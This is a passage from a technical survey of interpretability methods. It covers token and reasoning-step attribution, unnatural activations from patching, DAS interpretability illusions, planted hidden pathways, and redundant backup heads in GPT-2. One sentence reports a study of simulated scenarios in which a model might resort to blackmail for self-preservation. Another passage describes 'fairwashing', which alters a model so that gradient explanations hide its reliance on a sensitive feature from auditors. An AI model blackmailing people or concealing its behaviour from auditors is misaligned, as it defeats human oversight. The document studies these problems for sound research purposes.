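In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measure how much the choice of intervention affects tests of explanations. Each explanation is the 20% of tokens that a scoring method ranks highest. They keep those tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the model's original prediction remains. They repeat the test with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of random sets it beats, so a useless explanation should score about 50%.

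They removed the other tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. For example, suppose the input is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which preserves 79% of the prediction and has a win rate of 92%. Replacement might give "gorgeous a seductive an", which preserves 39% and has a win rate of 68%.

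Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four datasets. The table gives some of the win rates for explanations based on attention weights. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole reviews, and e-SNLI contains sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
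| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Changing the intervention moved 5 of the 28 results across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence. Most differences between deletion and replacement were small, but the largest reversed the ranking of two scoring methods. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scored slightly higher than gradients under deletion (86.4% versus 83.7%). Under replacement, gradients still scored 83.4%, while attention did worse than random tokens.

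Deletion more often gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement usually gave the higher rate on IMDB, probably because deleting 80% of a long review damages it severely. Masking was the least suitable intervention for these models. In a separate test of GPT-2 on SST-2, masking reduced the win rate for attention from 60% to 13%.

In deletion tests, gradient-based explanations did worse than random tokens in 14 of 28 cases, compared with 4 of 28 for attention. In many of the gradient failures, the gradient ranked a function word at the start of the sentence highest and did not pick out the words relevant to the task.

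Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two interventions and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Some of the disagreement may come from distorted outputs on unusual inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reduces this distortion with a simple correction, a single linear layer trained on the outputs of a frozen model. But deletion and replacement also test different changes to the input, so we should not expect any correction to make them agree completely.

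Auditors who can see only a model's answers must also account for how those answers vary from run to run. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a token for similar ones and samples several answers to each version of the prompt. A token counts as influential only if answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from one another.

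### Whole reasoning steps as units

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may want to know which steps affected the result. The findings can depend on whether the auditor tests single tokens or whole steps. On 50 grade-school maths problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured a necessity score of 0.13 for DeepSeek-R1-7B's reasoning when they removed tokens and 0.80 when they removed steps. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 0.48 and 0.08, so neither unit consistently gives the higher score.

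Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take whole steps as the units in a method called AttriCoT, which works as follows:

1. Split the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Delete one unit, keep the rest of the text unchanged, and run the model on it.
3. Record the average log-probability per token of every later unit.
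4. Repeat for each unit, and fit a linear model that predicts a unit's log-probability from which earlier units are present.

The coefficients are the importance scores. When each run deletes only one unit and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, a coefficient is the drop in log-probability that the deletion caused. One forward pass per unit is enough to score every pair of units, because each pass measures the effect on all later units at once.

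Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units together, up to 20% of them, and measuring how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. On grade-school maths problems, deleting the units AttriCoT ranked highest caused a fall 3% to 19% larger, depending on the model, than deleting those ranked highest by the better version of a masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025). The test favours AttriCoT somewhat because both use the same intervention and metric, while the masking method measures changes in the whole predicted distribution. Adding runs that delete two units at a time improved the result by less than 1%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model can't capture much about how steps combine.

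A derivative can accurately predict the effect of a continuous intervention on a reasoning token. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) gradually scaled down a reasoning token's residual stream at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Among the positions with the largest effects in eight chains of reasoning, the median change in the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. Deleting the token from the text is a much larger intervention, because it removes the token's state at every layer and shifts the positions of later tokens.

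The type of intervention also matters for reasoning steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally changed the activations at later steps more than paraphrasing it did. The model could often still reach the correct answer from the other steps.

AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed, so its scores explain one particular chain of reasoning but don't show what the model would have written without the deleted step. *Thought Branches* (2025) studies that by letting the model generate a new continuation. Since the model may then restate the deleted idea, the method resamples until the idea is absent and counts how many attempts this takes. Important planning statements were hard to eliminate, but removing them had large effects. In simulated scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail,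 sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so.

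## Unnatural activations: when the intervention is the measure that misleads

An intervention gives the true effect of the change it makes, but that change can put the network in a state that no input would produce. The response to such a state may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. In that case, the derivative can be the better guide, although most of the comparisons so far have treated it as an estimate of the intervention's effect.

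Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem early for inputs, using a retraining test. Retraining on the altered images restored most of the classifier's lost accuracy, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the classifier. Retraining doesn't help with an internal component, because it would produce a different network from the one under study.

### One component, five replacement values

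A small example shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose that prompts have one of two topics and mention two names in one of two orders. A component b encodes the topic as 0 or 6. A component a encodes both the topic and the name order, and equals b + 2 or b + 4. Across all prompts, a is therefore 2, 4, 8 or 10, and these values are equally common. The rest of the network computes

M = (a − b) + 3 · ReLU(a − b − 5).

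On every real prompt a − b is 2 or 4, so the ReLU outputs zero and M depends only on the name order. The clean run has a = 4 and b = 0, which gives M = 4 and a slope of 1. The table shows the effect of changing a while b stays at 0.

| Replacement | New value of a | Linear estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Mean | 6 | +2 | +5 |
| Resample | 2, 4, 8 or 10 | +2 on average | +8 on average |
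| Counterfactual (other name order) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The true effects differ in sign, ranging from −4 to +8. The linear estimate is wrong for mean and resample ablation, but the whole error comes from a ReLU that never fires on a real prompt. The linear estimate therefore describes normal operation better than the true effect does in both rows.

Mean ablation goes wrong because averaging a over both topics gives a value that fits neither. Resampling uses only real values of a, but half of them come from the other topic and do not match b. Zero ablation also creates an unnatural state, since a − b is never 0, although this has no downstream effect here. Only the counterfactual patch leaves the network in a state that a real prompt produces, because the matched prompt has the same topic.

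Li and Janson proposed the last option in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024). Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest to normal on average across the dataset. In the example, the average squared error is 46 for zero, 23.5 for the mean and about 96 for resampling. The best constant is 5, which gives an error of 11. Larger constants would reduce the error on the second topic, but they would make the ReLU fire on the first.

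No other constant does less damage than the optimal one, and replacing a with random draws does at least as much on average. The remaining loss is therefore a cleaner measure of how much the network depends on the information in a, but only over a dataset. On a single prompt, the optimal constant can have an effect of either sign, and it may not be a value that a naturally takes.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

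Resampling fails in the example even though a does take the values 8 and 10 naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that this problem is general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Swapping coordinates is always safe only if every combination of natural coordinate values is natural. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property.

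They then measured how far three common methods move activations from the natural distribution:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations. They tested it on 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural activations from layer 25 of the same model.
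- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace such that copying only that part from another run changes the output as intended. They took 1,000 activations from a published experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger between intervened and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

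Whether a divergence from natural activations matters depends on how the rest of the network responds. A divergence is called harmless if it does not affect later computation. For instance, the next weight matrix may map the change to zero, or the intervention may change the size of a number when the next layer uses only its sign. A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

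Mean-difference patching can do this even in a tiny network. In their example, the outputs of three ReLUs are added to give a score, and a positive score means class A. Only the first two ReLUs fire on natural class-A inputs, and none fire on class-B inputs. Adding the mean difference to the two class-B activations gives both a positive score, as intended. But one of the patched activations gets its whole score from the third ReLU, which never fires on a natural input, so the patch appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

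The same activation can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They added a third class, C, to the network, along with a context signal that favours it. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the patched activation makes the network predict class C, while natural activations do not. Testing the patch only at lower signals would miss this change.

The harm also depends on what the intervention is for. Which ReLU produces the effect may not matter if the aim is to steer a model towards class A, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to show that the model normally represents class A along the patched direction.

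To reduce divergence, they added a penalty on the distance between each intervened activation and the average of natural activations that encode the same values. On a synthetic task, training DAS with only a version of this penalty lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. But a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

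### Patching a direction the network does not use

An earlier dispute concerned one kind of hidden pathway. Patching along a direction v, a vector of length 1, changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

a → a + ((a′ − a) · v) v.

For this patch to work, the two inputs must differ along v, and the rest of the network must respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that v can meet both conditions when it is the sum of two unrelated directions. The first, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but stays constant on real inputs. Patching along v then uses the variation in the disconnected direction to move the activation along the dormant one.

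Their example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose x = 1 in the clean run and x = 5 in the run we patch from, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction that weights the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

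The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. DAS searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. The matrix after these neurons maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. With the disconnected part of the learned direction removed, patching along the rest reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream had a much larger effect, reducing the logit difference by 140.7%.

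Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion and argued that similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the pattern will be common but reject the label. They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from having components along disconnected directions, so a sound representation will often have a disconnected part too.

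To support this, they apply the removal test to the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The test therefore seems to reject the right unit.

But that result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it restores the full effect. The illusory direction also keeps 100% of its effect with rescaling, but only 40% without it. The output of this network depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

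Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while their own DAS experiments typically reach much higher rates, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

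The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the term "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

In GPT-2's MLP, patching a single direction had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, if those directions together make it up. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

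Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) between two runs and the gradient of the metric is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the metric by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, because this omits the perpendicular part of the change, which has an effect of −0.207. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction changes the metric by 0.5. This second case has the form of the illusion, because the first coordinate is disconnected (it changes between runs but doesn't affect the metric) and the second is dormant (it affects the metric but doesn't change between runs).

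When all inputs share one gradient direction, the largest possible ratio of part to whole depends only on the angle θ between the gradient and the average change:

largest ratio = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At the final state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7°, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Copying the whole final state reproduces the other run's answer exactly, so any larger effect must come from the choice of direction.

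DAS usually chooses such a direction because its standard loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the effect grows. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Changing only the loss, to a squared error that targets the whole-state effect, brought the median result within 3% of that effect, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

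The same thing happened inside the network. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. For a film review containing "I cherished it", copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 9% of the way to the other run's answer, while DAS moved it 86%.

At 4,300 of the 18,221 combinations, DAS changed the answer even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total change.

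Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect, which takes only a few forward passes. The comparison measures inflation but can't identify the mechanism. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison shows no inflation. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although further experiments by Makelov and colleagues supported it.

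### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B) and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway starts from a unit that computes

ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u makes the unit fire.

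They added 24 such units at a time and varied where the output went:

- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream through new units.
- Hijack pathways add to the input of one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the addition over 64 neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons but keep each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

One task was subject–verb agreement, and the other was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it produced the other run's answer. Liu and Chen counted a success as wrong-mechanism if switching off the planted pathways reversed that answer. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

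They first tested whether these cases could be identified by the patched activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour or from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. They also tested a procedure from Grant and colleagues, which adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks downstream instead:

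1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range, one layer at a time.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, and divide by its typical size on natural prompts.

For example, if the typical logit difference is 4 and clamping lowers it from 3 to −1, the score is 1. If a change has no effect on later layers, the score is 0. A variant first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones, which can also reveal unnatural combinations.

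The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to natural activations (both measures) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
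| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. This also limits how much a penalty on distance at the patched site can help.

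Clamping scores high partly because the first three kinds of pathway push individual neurons out of their natural range, which is what clamping detects. In-range pathways are harder to detect, and clamping alone scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B, so detecting in-range pathways remains an unsolved problem.

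DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. When it was trained on the pronoun task with one of the first three kinds present, those pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the agreement task, where the model's own signal is stronger, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In another search, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the 32 directions of largest variance and from the direction it had found in the original model. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

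In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with the first three kinds of pathway, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty didn't fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes on that task still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

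### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successes that lost more than a typical logit difference. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes lost that much in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. Even a restricted search that excluded only one main direction and the direction DAS had already found produced no such cases among 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B. The model's own signal probably spans more directions than the search excluded.

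Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes (32%) failed the clamping test, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when the search excluded four main directions. On pronouns, the shares were 14% and 12%. The restricted search rarely succeeded on agreement, so the 49 cases were about 2% of attempts. All 49 occurred at the last token in layer 20, where the intervention pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range.

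These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because without planted pathways there is no known answer to check against. Clamping can also overstate a pathway's importance if later layers respond to the clamp itself.

The evidence for low rates elsewhere is also limited. Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to the planted pathways and caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. All of their interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, so the results don't settle how common illusions are inside MLP layers.

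### Gradients depend on unnatural states too

A derivative describes the network's response to small changes in every direction, including directions that real inputs never take, even though computing it doesn't change any activations. In the three-unit network, the derivatives with respect to the hidden units are 0, 2 and 1. The second unit has the largest derivative, although its activation is zero on every input. Attribution patching avoids the mistake of ranking this unit first, because it multiplies the derivative by the change in the unit's activation, which is zero.

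A different change to the same network is harder to catch. The first and third units are always equal on real inputs, so the output can be

c · h₁ + 2h₂ + (1 − c) · h₃

for any constant c without affecting the network's behaviour. At c = 10, the derivative with respect to the first unit is 10 and with respect to the third is −9. When x goes from 1 to 5, attribution patching gives these units effects of +40 and −36, and patching each unit separately gives the same numbers. The two measures agree perfectly here, but both describe states in which the first and third units differ, which no input produces.

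Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this for image classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). They showed how to turn any classifier into another that behaves the same on the data but has almost any gradient explanation the designer wants. They also demonstrated this on trained networks with several explanation methods. Someone could use the technique to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from an auditor who looks only at gradients.

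To remedy this, they kept only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the three-unit network, real inputs move the hidden units along (1, 0, 1), and the slope in that direction is c + (1 − c) = 1 for every c, so the manipulation doesn't change the projected gradient. But the projected gradient gives the first and third units equal weight, so it can't show which of them the network uses.

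## Redundant components: when the derivative and single removal both miss a cause

If two components can each sustain a behaviour alone, the derivative can be zero for both, and removing either one can have no effect, even though removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who compares the derivative with single removals then sees no sign of a missed cause, whereas saturation and thresholds make the two results disagree. More accurate attribution patching doesn't help, because the single-component effect it estimates is zero.

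### Two gates

Suppose two components a and b each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and

M = a + b − ab.

M is 1 if at least one component is present and 0 if both are absent, so M is a smooth version of a logical OR gate. The derivative is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. In the clean run a = b = 1, so both derivatives are zero. Setting only a or only b to zero leaves M at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

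The interaction term is the part of a joint effect that the single effects leave out:

I = Δ_ab − Δ_a − Δ_b.

Here I = −1 − 0 − 0 = −1, so the interaction accounts for the whole loss.

An AND gate, M = ab, needs both components. At a = b = 1, both derivatives are 1, and removing either component lowers M by 1. Removing both also lowers M by only 1, so I = −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. Removing one component at a time identifies both, but adding their effects counts the same loss twice, as with the query and key in the product example.

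The second-order correction for a single component adds nothing on the OR gate, because M is linear in a when b is fixed. Zhang and Wang note that the expansion for joint patches gains a term containing the mixed derivative with respect to both components. On the OR gate, the mixed derivative is −1 and each shift is −1, so the term is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which is the loss that the single-component terms miss. But the number of Hessian-vector products needed to compute this term for every pair in a network grows with the square of the number of components.

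The ordinary derivative misses the pair even when we know which pair to test. If a and b fall together, with a = b = t, then M = 2t − t², which has zero slope at t = 1, so the pair is saturated even though neither component is saturated alone. Integrated gradients can find the pair if its path moves both components at once, although moving everything together was a drawback for estimating single patches. On that path, the slope with respect to a is 1 − t, which averages one half, so each component receives half of the total.

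### Removing a component and restoring it

The result depends as much on the starting point as on the measure. The table compares removing components from the clean run with restoring them in a counterfactual run where a = b = 0.

| Gate | Intervention | Derivative for a | Effect of changing a alone | Effect of changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Remove from the clean run | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | Restore in the counterfactual run | 1 | +1 | +1 |
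| AND | Remove from the clean run | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| AND | Restore in the counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In an OR gate, each component is sufficient but not necessary, so restoring either one alone reveals its effect, but removing it alone does not. Removal works for an AND gate and restoration does not, because each component is necessary but not sufficient. The derivative detects a component in the same cases as the single intervention. The interaction term is negative for OR and positive for AND, whether components are restored or removed, but measuring it requires intervening on both components together.

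Running both directions would find every component of these two gates. In a real model, though, restoring a component copies the value it had in the clean run. If a backup contributes little while the main component is working, restoring its clean value underestimates what it would contribute without the main component. A late component's clean value also contains information from earlier components, so restoring it doesn't isolate the late component's own contribution.

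Testing larger sets of components soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior, removing two of them has no effect, so even testing every pair would not reveal their role.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented redundancy in a language model is in the IOI circuit, where three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads that can do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much zero-ablating these heads lowers the logit difference, which averages 2.57 on the paper's prompts.

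| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from single removals | Loss from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, about 11%. From this result alone, the heads that write the answer look like minor contributors. The redundancy is between the two groups, so removing the name movers together does not reveal it, and the loss is close to the sum of the three single losses. If each group is treated as one component, the interaction term is −1.30 + 0.28 + 0.30 = −0.72, more than half the size of the joint effect. About half of the original logit difference remains after all eleven heads are removed, so other parts of the model support the answer too.

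Removing the name movers raises the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. Whether the backups switch on at that point or were acting all along is a separate question. To test whether the rise matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps keep the answer correct.

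### Scoring a head by how much its effect grows

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method Gong and colleagues propose, looks for backups to a set of components that the researcher has already identified. For IOI, that set is the three name movers, and every other head is a candidate. The steps are:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Remove the name movers instead, and use the result as a new reference.
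3. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the size of the further change.
4. Subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3.

The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the clean run. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives a variance of zero. The measure doesn't use the names in the prompt, so the method needs no task-specific metric.

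On the OR gate, removing b changes M by 0 while a is present and by −1 once a is removed. The difference of −1 is the interaction term. With a larger removed set, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of its interaction terms with every non-empty subset of that set. CoAx therefore captures interactions among three or more heads without testing each combination. For IOI, it takes 283 runs beyond the clean one, while measuring only the pairwise terms would take 567.

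Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to scores that examine one component at a time in the intact model. Their example has the output

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is the main component and b the backup. Multiplying out gives q + b − qb, the OR gate again. They add a third component, n, which has the same activation as b but no connection to the output. In the intact model, b and n both have an activation of 1, a derivative of 0 and a removal effect of 0. Any score that depends only on those three quantities must rate them equally. Once q is gone, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

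The proof doesn't cover measures that relate components to one another. For example, the mixed derivative in the intact model is −1 for q and b but 0 for q and n. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with the size of the name movers' outputs across prompts. Without removing anything, this ranking found the backups almost as well as CoAx did.

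### The state examined matters more than the measure

Gong and colleagues compared methods by computing each one's AUROC for distinguishing backups from the other candidates. They tested two gradient methods and real ablation in the intact model and in the model without its name movers, and also tested the difference between the two results. The AtP* row uses only the part of AtP* that handles cancelling effects. This part repeats the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time and averages the absolute values of the results.

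| Measure of a head's effect | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Real ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

In these results, the choice of states mattered far more than the choice between a derivative and an intervention. CoAx, the bottom-right entry, scores 0.941, and AtP* reaches 0.938 when it compares the same two states. The best score from the intact model is 0.665. Moving from the intact model to the comparison within a row raises the score by 0.26 to 0.34, while switching between gradients and real ablations within a column changes it by at most 0.06.

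The gradient recovers for the same reason as in the OR gate, where the derivative with respect to b is 1 − a, which is 0 in the intact state and 1 once a is removed. Scores from the damaged model alone do worse than the difference between damaged and intact scores because they also rank highly the heads that matter in both states. Subtracting the intact score removes those heads.

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 somewhat overstates CoAx's advantage, because both numbers come from zero ablation. With mean ablation, removing one head at a time from the intact model reaches 0.753, and CoAx reaches 0.974. AUROC is also a poor measure of accuracy at the top of the ranking when only 8 of 141 candidates are backups. CoAx's top eight heads include four of the documented backups, and its top twenty include six. The top eight from AtP* on the intact model include none.

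Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, so the labels could favour a method that does the same. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second list from the heads' attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. Three of its five heads are documented backups. On this list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

The method depends on removing the right heads first. Removing only one of the three name movers still gave an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. Removing these instead gave an average AUROC of 0.40, so general damage to the model doesn't expose the backups.

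Evidence from other settings is much weaker. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between CoAx scores and a head's measured contribution to recovery averaged only 0.12 across twelve combinations of prompt format and removed heads. In eight other models of up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. With model families weighted equally, CoAx's choices caused an average of 6.7 times as much total damage as random ones. AtP* on the intact model did slightly better, at 6.9. A method can score well on this test by choosing any heads whose removal is damaging, whether or not they are backups, so the results don't establish how well CoAx finds backups in larger models.

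### Redundancy inside an attention head

Two positions can also substitute for each other within an attention head, an effect Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If an intervention lowers the first position's score until its weight reaches zero, the softmax moves that weight to the second position and the output stays at 1. Lowering only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Lowering both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

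To see what happens to the gradient, write sⱼ for the score at position j, αⱼ for its weight, and gⱼ for the derivative of M with respect to that weight. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂αⱼ/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and ∂αₖ/∂sⱼ = −αⱼαₖ for k ≠ j.

The chain rule adds up the effects through every weight:

∂M/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ αⱼαₖgₖ.

Since the weights sum to 1, 1 − αⱼ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

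∂M/∂sⱼ = αⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ αₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Each term is small if the other position has a small weight or if the two positions have similar effects on M. In the example, the second position has a large weight but the same effect as the first, and the third has a different effect but zero weight. The derivative is therefore zero.

Both weights here are 0.5, so they respond strongly to a change in score, unlike in a saturated softmax, where one weight is near 1 or 0. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do in AtP*, still gives zero, which is the correct effect of changing one score. The vanishing gradient also affects earlier components that influence the score through a query or a key, because their derivatives pass through the score.

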